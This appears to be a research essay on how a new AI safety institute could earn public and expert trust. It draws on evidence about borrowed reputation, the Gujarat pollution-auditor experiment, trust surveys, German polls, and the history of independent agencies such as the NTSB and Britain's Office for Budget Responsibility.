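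Firms with prominent partners or corporate shareholders went public sooner and at higher valuations. The effect was much larger when investors knew little about the firm. Chicago Booth's *Building a Name* compares two firms from the sample. Invitron was less than three years old when it went public with Monsanto as a shareholder, and the statistical results implied that this connection raised its market value by 91%. Cytogen had a similarly respected shareholder, American Cyanamid, but was already six years old. Its predicted gain was less than 1%, because investors could judge the firm by its own record.

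The study was not an experiment, and prominent companies may choose newcomers that are already better than their rivals. Prominent partners also bring practical help, such as experience in getting a drug past regulators. Stuart and colleagues tried to separate this help from the transfer of status and attributed much of the benefit to status.

If the pattern holds for public bodies, an endorsement will be worth most to an institute in its first two or three years. One endorsement may also lead to others. In the biotechnology sample, firms with well-known shareholders were more likely to attract prominent partners and investment banks. According to Chicago Booth, young firms can also gain attention through their boards, as Gilead Sciences did with two former American cabinet secretaries and the chairman of Intel. A scientific advisory board could do the same for a new institute.

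Investors wanted to know whether a firm would succeed, not whether it would publish bad news about its partner. Praise from a large developer might therefore reassure other developers but make a consumer group more suspicious. A foreign institute is probably a safer endorser if it has no domestic company to protect.

Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Building trust through messaging and new e-government services in Kenya*, tested endorsement in an experiment. They told respondents about a new website for public services and randomly described its provider as a trusted company, the government or a partnership between the two. Hearing about the partnership did not raise people's trust in the government.

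The Kenyan result doesn't necessarily contradict the biotechnology study. Kenyans had years of experience with their government, much as investors had six years of evidence about Cytogen. A new institute is less familiar, so a partner may have more influence on what people think of it. But if the public regards the institute as just another part of the government, the Kenyan result is the better guide.

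### What happens when public agencies merge

Luoma-aho and Makikangas (2014), in *Do public sector mergers (re)shape reputation?*, followed four Finnish public bodies that the government merged into two. They compared stakeholders' views of the old bodies a year before the merger with their views of the new ones two years after it. Most of the old reputation survived. Stakeholders still considered the organisations expert and trustworthy, and still complained of heavy bureaucracy, but no longer saw them as international and esteemed. In both mergers, one partner's earlier reputation slightly dominated the result. Stakeholders also expected more of the new bodies than of the old ones.

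These organisations brought their staff and tasks into the mergers, so the study may overstate how much reputation would pass to a small institute with mostly new staff and a new subject. It has no comparison group of agencies that did not merge, and Luoma-aho and Makikangas warn that the findings may apply only where trust in the public sector is high. Still, of these studies, it is the closest to the case of an institute with a parent agency, and it shows that a new organisation can inherit an unflattering reputation.

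People may also judge a public body by its type. Luoma-aho (2008), in *Sector reputation and public organisations*, found that different types of public organisation have their own fairly stable reputations. An institute that looks like a research laboratory might therefore start with a different reputation from one that looks like an inspectorate, even if neither has a parent agency. That would give a government a reason to imitate a respected type of body as well as a particular foreign institute.

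Legitimacy, which Majone thought politicians could not hand over, may be harder to pass on than a reputation for expertise. *Citizens' perceptions of the legitimacy of independent agencies* reports that a good reputation adds little to an agency's legitimacy in the eyes of citizens, while a bad one does significant harm. Agencies can reduce the harm by stressing the scientific basis of their work. This fits Aaker and Keller's advice to talk about the new product itself.

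The studies of firms need more caution when applied to an institute. A shopper who buys an unfamiliar ice cream because of its brand soon knows whether it is good, and can buy a different one next time. Few people can check whether an AI model was as safe as an institute reported, and they can't choose a different government to test it. A borrowed reputation might therefore last longer for an institute than for a product, whether or not the institute deserves it. The biotechnology investors are a better guide to developers and foreign partners, who have experts to examine an institute and a lot to lose if they misjudge it. The brand studies, in which people judge something they know little about, are probably closer to how the public will react.

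### What should transfer

An institute should inherit its parent agency's reputation for following procedure more easily than the agency's reputation for technical skill, at least when the institute's subject is new to the agency. A rule about confidential documents works much the same way whether the documents describe a bridge or an AI model, but skill at testing bridges is of little use for testing AI models.

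A made-up example shows how much this might matter. As in the earlier calculation, one model in ten is dangerous. An audience believes the parent agency finds 80% of the dangers in its own field and publishes 90% of what it finds, and expects an unknown body to find 40% and publish 50%. Because the new institute works under the parent's publication rules, the audience's estimate of its candour moves four-fifths of the way from the unknown body's figure to the parent's. The audience's estimate of its competence moves only one-fifth of the way.

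| What the audience believes about the institute | Share of dangers found | Share of findings published | Chance of danger after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is an unknown body | 40% | 50% | 8.2% |
| It has inherited part of the parent's reputation | 48% | 82% | 6.3% |
| It has also hired testers as good as the parent's | 80% | 82% | 3.7% |
| It is exactly like the parent | 80% | 90% | 3.0% |

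In this example the parent's name helps, but the institute gains more by adding testers whom the audience respects. The figures assume that the parent has a reputation for candour. An agency can scrupulously follow rules that let a minister block publication.

Researchers could test the prediction by describing the same institute to two groups of scientists, naming the parent agency to only one group, and asking both to rate the institute's procedures and technical skill. Naming the parent should raise the ratings for procedures more than those for skill. If it raised both equally, the scientists would be extending their general good opinion of the parent to the institute without considering fit.

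Distrust of the parent should also pass to the institute, perhaps more readily than trust does. The Finnish stakeholders still complained about bureaucracy after the merger, and citizens' views of legitimacy respond more to a bad reputation than to a good one. A parent that scientists admire but the public distrusts would help an institute with scientists and hurt it with the public. If distrust does pass on, people in the same survey who already disliked the parent should trust the institute less when they learn of the connection.

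The influence of a parent or partner should also fade as the institute publishes its own work, as it did for the older biotechnology firms. The parent's or partner's name should strongly affect how readers receive the institute's first report, but have very little effect by the thirtieth. If the name still matters a great deal by then, the institute's reports may be giving readers too little detail to judge it by.

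A failure by the institute may damage its parent agency, although the evidence is mixed. In an experiment reported in *The reciprocal effects of extension quality and fit on parent brand attitude*, a poor or ill-fitting new product left people's opinion of the parent brand unchanged or even improved it slightly. Milberg, Cuneo Zuñiga and colleagues (2023) combined the experiments on this question in *Parent brand susceptibility to negative feedback effects from brand extensions* and concluded that harm to the parent depends on the fit between the products and on whether the news about the new product is good or bad. The quality of the parent brand made no clear difference, so an excellent reputation may give an agency no extra protection. They also found that some of the apparent harm was due to how researchers designed their experiments.

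Even a small risk could change how a parent agency behaves. An agency that fears embarrassment may check the institute's tests more carefully, as the models of Wernerfelt and Choi would predict. It may also hold back an accurate but unwelcome finding because a quarrel with a developer or a minister would hurt the rest of its work. An older agency with many other duties has more to lose from such a quarrel than a stand-alone institute, so the parent that lends an institute the most reputation may also have the strongest reason to withhold such findings.

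## Experiments and surveys: which evaluators are accurate and which are trusted

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether different working conditions would make private pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat more honest. To check whether auditors had softened their findings, the researchers had engineers repeat the measurements and compared the results with the auditors' reports. The experiment measured the accuracy of reports. Whether people believe such reports is a separate question, which researchers have studied mostly through surveys.

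### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Under a scheme that Gujarat's High Court introduced in 1996, plants with a high potential for pollution must submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure pollutants in the air and waste water, and report to the plant and the state's pollution control board. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing inaccurate reports.

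Plants could shop around for a lenient auditor. They reported paying about 24,000 rupees per audit on average, but Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the sample, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements. The board, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information.

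Auditors working under the usual system reported that 93% of plants met the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in boiler exhaust. When engineers measured the same plants, 59% of their readings were above the limit. The auditors reported 73% of their readings as just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of the permitted level, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. A plant that narrowly passes presumably attracts less attention than one that fails, and an auditor who invents a narrow pass saves the cost of measuring. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

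The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed about half of them in a reformed system for the 2009 and 2010 audits and left the rest in the usual one. In the reformed system, each plant had to accept a randomly assigned auditor. Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, slightly more than the average audit cost. Engineering colleges that did not compete for these plants' business repeated a random 20% of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied auditors' pay to their accuracy. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

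Duflo and colleagues expected the effect of each change to depend on the others. If plants could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable even with some repeat checks. If nobody checked, auditors could keep a higher fee without doing more work, or hand part of it back to the plant. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of measuring.

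| Measure, near the end of the second year | Usual system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particulate readings just below the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings that falsely showed compliance, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
| Average under-reporting, all pollutants, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The reform reduced auditors' false reports of compliance by about 80% and their under-reporting of pollution by nearly 70%. The auditors were still not entirely honest, since they reported far more particulate readings just below the limit than the engineers did.

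Better auditors do not seem to explain the improvement. Nine audit firms worked in both systems in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the reformed system than at a plant in the other. The firms already knew how to measure pollution, and they did it more honestly when they had a reason to.

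It is harder to tell which part of the reform mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of it as a package. Reported pollution in the reformed system jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the money helped. But every auditor in that system became eligible for it at the same time, so this was not a randomised comparison. There was also tentative evidence that the checks helped. Near the end of the experiment, engineers began making unannounced visits to plants in the usual system too, and auditors whose clients had recently been visited reported more accurately.

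About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed system than in the comparison group. A few extremely dirty comparison plants account for part of this difference. It shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the highest readings are capped, although Duflo and colleagues thought those readings were genuine. The reduction came almost entirely from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits did not clearly increase.

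The board's penalties help explain this. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, the board threatened to close the plant or ordered its electricity cut off in over 70% of cases. When they found pollution at less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10% of cases. Very dirty plants therefore had much more to lose from an accurate report than plants slightly over the limit.

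### What carries over to an AI safety institute

An AI safety institute already has the equivalent of the central pool because the government pays for its tests. A developer therefore cannot reward a favourable report with a fee or switch to a cheaper rival. This is probably the experiment's strongest argument for public institutes over private evaluators that developers hire.

But an institute without legal powers has no equivalent of random assignment. Plants in the reformed system had to accept their auditors, whereas developers decide whether an institute can test their unreleased models. An institute that wants to test the next model therefore has some of the same temptation to report leniently as an auditor who wants next year's contract. A law requiring access could remove that temptation, and so might an agreement that commits a developer to several years of access regardless of what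 the institute reports.

Repeat checks would be easier to introduce. A foreign institute or a university laboratory could repeat a random sample of an institute's evaluations on the same version of the model and publish how far the results differed. Institutes already run joint tests, but the partners plan these together and each knows the other is watching.

The share of reports that should be checked depends on how many tests an institute runs. If each report has a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who falsifies ten reports has an 89% chance of having at least one of them checked. For an institute that softened three reports in a year, the chance would be only 49%. A body that tests few models might need someone to check half its reports, which would raise that 49% to 88%.

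Test results are also harder to compare for AI models. The engineers in Gujarat used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors and compared their readings with a fixed legal limit. With an AI model, two honest laboratories may get different results because one gave the model better tools or more attempts. A discrepancy would be a reason to investigate, but weak evidence of dishonesty. Paying testers for accuracy would be riskier still, since those who earned more by agreeing with a second laboratory might adopt its mistakes. Duflo and colleagues warned that even in Gujarat, the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors.

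The behaviour of the firms that worked in both systems also gives reason to doubt that an institute is candid or timid by nature. The calculation about costly signals assumed that candour was a fixed trait, so one damaging report made an institute's other reports more believable. If candour depends on the arrangements for each job, an institute might report honestly on a company it will never need again and gently on one whose next model it badly wants to test. Readers would then learn less from a damaging report on the first company than the calculation suggested. It would also be a mistake to rely on hiring people known for integrity without changing their incentives.

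The experiment is less informative about pressure from ministers. The auditors' conflict of interest came from their clients, while the pollution board wanted accurate reports. An institute's funder may itself prefer a softer finding, in which case paying the institute from a central pool of public money would not solve the problem. The funding would also have to be protected from cuts.

Nobody should expect accurate testing alone to make AI models safer. In Gujarat, the plants that cut their pollution were those with the most to fear from the board's penalties, and an institute without enforcement powers cannot impose comparable ones. Some developers will fix a fault because they want a safe product or fear bad publicity, but the Gujarat experiment did not test how much difference those motives make.

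### What persuades the public

Duflo and colleagues did not ask whether the reform made anyone trust the auditors more. Researchers who study trust usually describe a public body to survey respondents, randomly vary one detail, and compare the answers. These survey experiments can isolate the effect of a single design choice, which the Gujarat study mostly could not. However, they measure what people say after reading a short description, and most are about regulators, whereas AI safety institutes are not regulators.

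The most relevant experiment tested whether openness increases trust in regulators. In *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues (2021) showed a representative sample of 1,546 people a regulator's decision to punish an organisation or let it off. The regulators covered financial markets, education and health care. Some people also learned how the regulator had reached its decision, and others learned its reasons. Openness significantly increased trust in only two of the three regulators, and giving reasons had a larger effect than describing the process.

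Several of the researchers worked for Dutch supervisors in these three sectors, so they knew such decisions from practice and may have had some interest in the outcome. But the result was mixed, which does little to promote their employers.

If the finding applies to an AI safety institute, its public reports should explain in plain language why it reached its conclusions. Scientists will need a separate technical report to repeat the tests. The institute must therefore have the staff to write both reports and permission to publish them.

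A general right to information appears to increase trust less than an actual explanation does. *Latent transparency and trust in government* reports two experiments in which some American adults were reminded of the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request government documents, or told that government data were openly available. Awareness of the Act was unrelated or slightly negatively related to trust in government agencies, although the researchers had expected such knowledge to increase it.

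This fits poorly with the prediction from theories of delegation that audiences will trust an institute sooner if it has a legal right to publish. The public may not care about that right until the institute uses it. The right could still matter indirectly by making frank reports possible. Developers and foreign partners may also give it more weight than the public does, because they read agreements closely.

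A regulator's disclosures can also affect trust in the industries it supervises. *Regulators as guardians of trust* tested this with a representative sample of 5,303 people and twelve versions of a regulator's disclosures, and found a modest positive effect that depended on the circumstances. An institute's reports might similarly make people more confident in AI companies without changing their opinion of the institute. That would be a good outcome if the companies' models were safe, but if the institute had missed a danger, its report would have made people trust the companies more than they should.

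Legal powers seem to make little difference to public trust. According to the Brechner Center's *Study: Regulatory enforcement powers can slightly increase public trust*, a summary of research in several European countries, people trusted regulators of farming, banking and health data slightly more when those regulators could impose large fines. The effect varied between countries and was most noticeable among people who began with little trust in these bodies. A government that denies its institute enforcement powers to reassure developers therefore probably loses little public trust, but it may lose other things, including the kind of threat that made Gujarat's plants clean up.

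These experiments measure different outcomes, so ranking their effects would be misleading. Even ordinary polls are hard to compare. *Measuring citizen trust in regulatory agencies*, a systematic review of recent research and seven major international surveys, found that high-quality measures of trust in regulators were lacking. Survey questions are often about "the government" or "institutions" in general, and the answers reveal little about trust in a small technical body that most respondents have never heard of.

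### Whom Germans would trust to test AI

*TÜV KI-Studie 2026* (2026) found that 55% of respondents would most trust independent testing organisations to check the safety of AI systems reliably, while 6% would most trust the manufacturers. The German polling company forsa surveyed 1,009 people aged 16 and over between 27 October and 6 November 2026. It conducted the survey for TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing organisations, which inspect cars, lifts and industrial equipment.

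With a sample of this size, the 55% figure has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap. But the testers' lead is unsurprising, because few people would expect a company to be the best judge of its own product. The announcement gives no figure for public authorities. If respondents could choose only one answer, 39% either chose something else or had no opinion, and some of them may have preferred a government body. People who chose "independent testing organisations" may also have been thinking of a private company, a public institute or both.

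TÜV-Verband has a commercial interest in the survey's results. ap Verlag (2026), a German trade publisher, reported the same figures in an article about the TÜV organisations' first joint certification programme for AI, which they plan to offer to companies from 2027. TÜV-Verband has also proposed that independent testing organisations carry out technical evaluations of advanced models alongside the German AI safety institute, which would help develop methods, secure access to the models and prepare the results for government. This arrangement might be a sensible way to get a new institute working quickly, but it would also bring work to TÜV-Verband's members. This interest is a reason to look closely at which questions TÜV-Verband asked and which answers it chose to publicise, though it does not make forsa's figures wrong.

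The same poll found that 87% of Germans favoured strengthening the country's AI safety institute. This is weak evidence of confidence in the institute itself, which was new and had hardly any record for people to judge. Respondents also supported nearly every other safety measure in the poll: 94% supported mandatory independent tests of high-risk AI before its use, 95% wanted companies to report serious safety incidents, and 83% wanted the United States and China included in international safety agreements. People who are worried about AI will probably agree that more should be done about it, whichever body the question mentions.

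The share of respondents who thought that AI posed risks nobody could yet assess rose from 79% in 2025 to 90% in 2026. In a separate telephone poll of 1,006 people in October, which ap Verlag also reported, 85% wanted stricter rules for especially powerful AI, and 49% feared that AI acting on its own could wipe out humanity. Bitkom commissioned that poll, and since some of its members would have to follow stricter rules, it had no obvious reason to exaggerate the demand for them. The poll had no question about whom people would trust to test the models.

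Both polls show that Germans want someone to check AI, and the TÜV poll shows that they do not want manufacturers to do it alone. The polls are much weaker evidence that Germans want a government institute to do it. People in countries with less trust in the state, or without a long tradition of private technical inspection, might answer differently.

### Whether the trust is deserved

The Gujarat experiment makes the German result look less reassuring. A company that buys a certificate from a testing organisation chooses and pays its own examiner, much as the Gujarat plants did. In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its auditor directly. The testers most Germans trust may therefore work under the kind of arrangement that produced false readings in Gujarat. A public institute, which fewer people may have thought of, avoids at least that conflict of interest.

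The TÜV organisations may still report accurately. Gujarat's auditors were small firms competing on price, and a large organisation with a famous name has more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that auditors have a stronger reason to protect their reputations when there are only a few of them in a market, but add that recent American experience suggests this is not enough to keep reports reliably good unless a regulator supervises the auditors. Finding out whether the TÜV organisations deserve the public's trust would require repeating a sample of their tests.

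A body can also deserve more trust than it gets. If an institute tests well but publishes little, pollsters may find that nobody has heard of it. Better publicity would improve its standing without making its tests more accurate, and would work about as well for a careless institute. But low trust is sometimes justified, as it was in Gujarat.

Researchers could study trust and accuracy together by giving people both sound and faulty evaluation reports, and randomly varying how each report looked and who signed it. If an official crest or a well-known partner increased trust in the faulty reports as much as in the sound ones, it would make the institute look credible without helping readers judge its work. A feature that increased trust only in the sound reports, such as a full account of the method, would be much more valuable. Scientists would probably notice more faults than the public,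 so the experiment would need to include both groups.

Public polls tell us almost nothing about which evaluators developers and ministers trust, because a sample of a thousand adults is unlikely to include anyone who decides whether a company hands over an unreleased model. *What drives trust in regulatory agencies* came closer to these audiences with an experiment on 752 decision-makers in six countries, including politicians, ministry officials, interest groups and regulated companies. One factor it tested was whether the regulator was a national or a European Union body, which seemed to make no difference to how much they trusted it. If people in AI companies think the same way, an institute would not gain their trust just by moving from one level of government to another.

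But that experiment dealt with regulators, whose rules companies have to follow whether they trust them or not. A survey of the companies that build the most advanced models could not produce meaningful percentages because there are so few of them, and their executives would have reasons to be polite about an institute their government supports. Ministers may also praise an institute in a questionnaire but ignore its warnings when a large investment is at stake.

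The actions of ministers and developers are better evidence of their trust in an institute than their survey answers. A minister who delays a popular project because of an institute's report is risking public support to act on its findings. A developer that submits its next model after an unfavourable report probably trusts the testers, unless it is only being prudent. After a favourable report, the developer may only be hoping for another one.

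## The history of older agencies: independence, mandate and premises

Older agencies have had decades to come into conflict with ministers, and political scientists have recorded what happened to the people who ran them. Most of this research is about regulators and central banks, which have legal powers that AI safety institutes lack, but it is still useful evidence on whether rules about appointments, budgets and dismissal protect a public body in practice.

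### When governments grant independence on paper

In 2002, Gilardi scored the formal independence of 33 regulators of electricity, telecommunications, financial markets, food safety and medicines in seven Western European countries. His index has 21 items in five groups: the position of the agency's head, the position of its board, its relations with government and parliament, its control over its own money and organisation, and its regulatory powers. Each item scores between 0 and 1, and each group counts for a fifth of the total. These are some of the items:

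| Rule | Scores 0 | Scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the head's term | No fixed term | More than eight years |
| Who appoints the head | One or two ministers | The agency's own board |
| Dismissal of the head | Whenever the appointer likes | Impossible |
| Reappointment of the head | More than once | Never |
| Source of the budget | Government | Outside the government |
| Who, apart from a court, can overturn a decision | The government, without conditions | Nobody |

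Where a ministry did the regulating itself, Gilardi scored it as zero. The highest scores were 0.75, for the Belgian and Italian energy regulators.

Governments gave more independence to economic regulators than to those responsible for food and medicines. They also gave regulators more independence in countries with few veto players, the parties or institutions that must agree before a policy can change. Gilardi argues that a government whose policies are already hard to reverse needs an independent agency less to make its promises believable. The type of regulation and the number of veto players together explained a little under half of the variation in independence. A country's openness to foreign trade and investment made no difference, although Majone had expected it to.

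The explanation does not work equally well everywhere. Gilardi (2007) found that veto players were related to independence in opposite ways for central banks and regulators, and that existing theories could not easily explain this.

Governments also copy each other. *The independence of regulatory authorities* (Gilardi and Maggetti, 2010) reports that a government was more likely to create an independent regulator when more of them already existed in other countries and sectors. Independence eventually became the normal choice in fields such as energy, and anyone who opposed it had to explain why. An agency's independent legal form may therefore depend more on when the government created it than on how much that government wanted to hear bad news.

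An AI safety institute looks for hazards, so it resembles a food safety agency more than an electricity regulator. If governments follow past practice, they will give it relatively little formal protection. But Gilardi's results only describe what governments chose to do, so they are not evidence that food safety agencies needed less protection.

The index also measures independence only from politicians, so it scores an agency funded by fees from the companies it regulates higher than one funded by a government grant. After the false audits in Gujarat, few people would recommend that an AI safety institute charge developers for tests to improve its score.

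### Independence in practice

Gilardi and Maggetti measure an agency's actual independence by how often its staff meet politicians, how often people move between the agency and politics, and how much influence politicians have on its budget and internal organisation. They ask similar questions about the agency's relations with the companies it regulates.

Among 16 Western European regulators, those with more formal independence were only slightly more independent of politicians in practice, and the difference was not statistically significant. Formal independence explained 5% of the variation in independence in practice. Germany's financial regulator, BaFin, and the Swedish competition authority were more independent in practice than on paper. The Swedish financial regulator and the Dutch telecommunications regulator had strong legal protection that did not seem to give them much freedom.

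Maggetti (2007) concluded from these agencies, in *De facto independence after delegation*, that formal independence is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. An agency's age, the number of veto players and its membership of European networks mattered more. The agencies most independent of industry took an active part in the networks, where they could get information and expertise from colleagues abroad. This supports Majone's hope that international partners would help an agency protect its integrity, although an agency that is already independent may also find it easier to take part.

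However, 16 agencies are too few to rule out a strong effect of the law. With both kinds of independence measured from 0 to 1, moving from no formal independence to complete formal independence raises actual independence by an estimated 0.37, but the margin of error means the true figure could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 1.3.

Hanretty and Koop's *Shall the law set them free* (2012) used a simpler measure on a larger sample. It recorded when 321 chief executives of 87 regulators in 17 countries took up and left their jobs. An agency counted as less independent if its heads left after short terms, or if a new head often arrived within six months of a change of government.

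In the cases behind these figures, governments most often removed the head of a regulator by waiting for a term to end and then declining to renew it. Portugal's government did this to the head of its competition authority, Abel Mateus, who had quarrelled with ministers over his treatment of former state-owned utilities. Some heads resigned after a dispute, as the director of Norway's financial regulator did in 1992. Open dismissals were rare, but after the Greek election of March 2004, the new government replaced the whole board of the financial markets regulator.

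In the raw data, formal and actual independence were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.03. A relationship appeared once Hanretty and Koop allowed for differences between countries, especially in the rule of law. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence then raised actual independence by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A similar increase in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, had more than twice the effect. The Greek financial regulator would have needed both a rule of law as strong as Norway's and nearly the strongest agency statute in the sample to become as independent as BaFin.

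The result for formal independence is somewhat fragile. It narrowly lost statistical significance, even at the lenient 10% level, when Hanretty and Koop counted new heads who arrived within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six. They also had to assume that long-serving heads were independent, though some may have survived by being obedient. They found no sign of this in the biographies of the longest-serving heads. Gordon Borrie, for example, ran Britain's Office of Fair Trading for sixteen years, mostly under Conservative governments, and later sat in the House of Lords for Labour.

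Hanretty and Koop's data suggest that an institute's director should serve a single long, non-renewable term. A minister then cannot use reappointment as a reward or a threat. But the institute would have to let a good director go, and few people are qualified for the job. A ministry that chose badly might also regret the long appointment.

### Who gets the job

Legal protection makes a post more valuable to politicians, because whoever holds it is harder to overrule or remove. *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016) examines about 700 senior appointments to more than 100 regulators in 16 Western European countries between 1996 and 2013. Ennser-Jedenastik searched biographies and news archives for appointees' links to political parties, such as having stood for election or worked for a minister.

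The share of people appointed who had ties to a governing party was 14% in the fifth of the sample with the least formal independence and 35% in the fifth with the most. After Ennser-Jedenastik controlled for differences between countries, agency age and size, and other factors, the predicted chance of appointing a government ally rose from 3% at the lowest level of formal independence to 26% at the highest. The odds of a party connection were nearly three times as high for chief executives as for other senior posts.

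Governments with a habit of appointing friends may feel more need to promise independence. Ennser-Jedenastik reduced this problem by comparing agencies within the same country, but he could not remove it. A party connection also doesn't prove that someone took orders. Still, *Independent Central Banks* describes a similar pattern among central bank governors. Their appointments became more political, especially after major reforms meant to insulate them from politics. The more political appointments were associated with worse inflation and less financial stability.

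These findings are compatible with Hanretty and Koop's. A strong statute may keep a director in office longer, which may also give a government more reason to appoint an ally. Ennser-Jedenastik cites his own earlier work showing that formal independence protects agency heads linked to the opposition, so an ally may well outlast the government that appointed them. This risk is particularly high for a new institute, because the same government usually chooses the first director and writes the rules that protect them at about the same time. Requiring a parliamentary committee to approve the choice would make it harder to appoint an ally quietly, but it wouldn't help much if the governing party controlled the committee.

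### What independence achieves

The best-known evidence that independence produces results comes from central banks. *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance* (Alesina and Summers, 1993) compared sixteen rich countries and found that those with politically controlled central banks tended to have higher and more variable inflation. Political control had little apparent effect on growth or unemployment. According to SUERF's *Central bank independence and inflation* (2023), independence and inflation had a nearly perfect negative correlation in the 1993 paper's data, which ran from 1955 to 1988.

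Later researchers doubted that central bank independence caused low inflation. The Congressional Research Service's *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance* notes the objection that independence may be only the immediate cause. For example, a public that hates inflation might demand both an independent bank and stable prices. The report also questions how researchers turned legal texts into scores. Some samples mixed periods of fixed and flexible exchange rates, under which central banks behave very differently regardless of their statutes.

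Reviews of the literature find a smaller but real effect. Klomp and de Haan (2010), in *Inflation and Central Bank Independence*, combined 59 studies and found clear publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results were more likely to be published. After allowing for this bias, they still found a genuine effect on inflation. Iwasaki and Uegaki (2015), in *Central Bank Independence and Inflation in Transition Economies*, collected 282 estimates and also found that more independence went with lower inflation, both in former communist countries and elsewhere. But SUERF adds that it is hard to find a statistically significant effect that holds across all groups of countries and all periods.

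Researchers still dispute the direction of cause and effect between central bank independence and inflation. VoxEU's *Central bank independence and inflation* explains that researchers trying to isolate the effect of independence have looked for a factor that influences inflation only through a bank's independence, but have not found a strong candidate. Baumann, Schomaker and Rossi (2020), whose work the column describes, built a causal model of inflation to get around this problem. They call the idea that independence lowers inflation a controversial hypothesis, despite decades of research on it.

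An AI safety institute would find it even harder to demonstrate such a benefit. Economists can measure inflation every month, but nobody publishes a comparable count of the dangerous models that testers missed. Central banks also set interest rates, so unlike an institute without powers, an independent bank can have an effect even if people are slow to believe it.

Maggetti looked more directly at whether agencies were believed, using newspaper coverage of two competition authorities in 2006 and 2007. Gilardi and Maggetti report that British newspapers described the Competition Commission, which was independent in practice, as credible but inefficient. The Swiss competition authority was also independent of politicians but did not receive the same treatment, apparently because it did not seem independent of the companies it regulated. Two agencies are too few to establish a rule, but the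 contrast suggests that an institute protected from ministers could still have trouble persuading journalists if it seemed too close to developers.

### An investigator without enforcement powers

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and other serious transport accidents, started work in 1967 as part of the new Department of Transportation. The board reached its own conclusions but relied on the department for money and administration. The department also contained the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft and runs air traffic control, so the board might have to blame its own department for a crash. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 removed the board from the department in 1975.

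The board's mandate is to determine the probable cause of an accident and recommend changes. It can't fine an airline or ground an aircraft. The transport secretary may reject its recommendations to the department but has to answer them in writing within 90 days. A government could give an AI safety institute the same arrangement without turning it into a regulator. Developers and ministries could reject a finding, but they would have to explain why in public.

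The rules on appointments and money make interference difficult and visible. The president nominates the board's five members for five-year terms, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to the same party. When the board asks the White House for money, it has to send Congress a copy of the request, so Congress can see what the White House cut.

Airlines and manufacturers supply technical experts to the board's investigations because they know their aircraft best. An institute similarly depends on developers' engineers. Courts cannot admit the board's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, which gives companies one less reason to be guarded with investigators. But the board also has a legal right to examine wreckage and demand records, so it can offend Boeing without being kept away from the next crash. Without such a right, an institute that copied the board's separation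 from enforcement would have only part of what makes the board credible.

### A promoter that was also a regulator

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened nuclear power to private companies in the United States. It gave the Atomic Energy Commission, the government's nuclear agency, the job of both encouraging the new industry and regulating its safety. The commission's engineers may have judged reactors honestly, but anyone who read a reassuring report from them knew that an alarming one would have hurt its efforts to encourage the industry.

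By the early 1970s, many critics thought no agency should do both jobs. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission. From January 1975, a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over safety, and a separate agency took over research and development.

The new regulator drew much of its staff from the old commission. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, a presidential inquiry led by the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that some of the old promotional attitude still influenced the regulator's work, as Stinchcombe's theory of founding forms would predict. Splitting an agency immediately removes the conflict from its legal duties, but its staff's habits may take much longer to change.

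An AI safety institute whose ministry is also trying to attract AI companies has a milder form of the same conflict. The word "innovation" in the American institute's new name also raises suspicion of this conflict, whatever its scientists do. Keeping promotion out of an institute's mandate from the start would be easier than removing it after a scandal.

### A forecaster that left the Treasury

Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility produces the official forecasts for the economy and the public finances. The finance minister, George Osborne, set it up in May 2010 because he thought people had stopped trusting forecasts that ministers controlled. Its first head, Alan Budd, worked with a small team inside the Treasury, the ministry whose plans he was supposed to assess.

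Within weeks, the office released some jobs figures earlier than planned, shortly before the prime minister faced questions about jobs in Parliament. Critics said the office was too close to ministers. The timing may have had an innocent explanation, but the office would have struggled to convince anyone of it because it was in the Treasury building and had no track record of its own.

The Office for Budget Responsibility moved out of the Treasury, and the Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011 established it in law. The finance minister needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss its chair. The office is entitled to the government information it needs and must publish its reports. The Act also keeps it out of some political arguments by allowing it to assess the government's policies but not the alternatives. An AI safety institute could set itself a similar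 limit by reporting how dangerous a model is without saying whether a minister should ban it.

Independence didn't protect the office from its own mistakes. On 26 November 2025, its report on the Budget measures became available online before the finance minister, Rachel Reeves, had announced them in her speech. The office's chair, Richard Hughes, resigned within a week.

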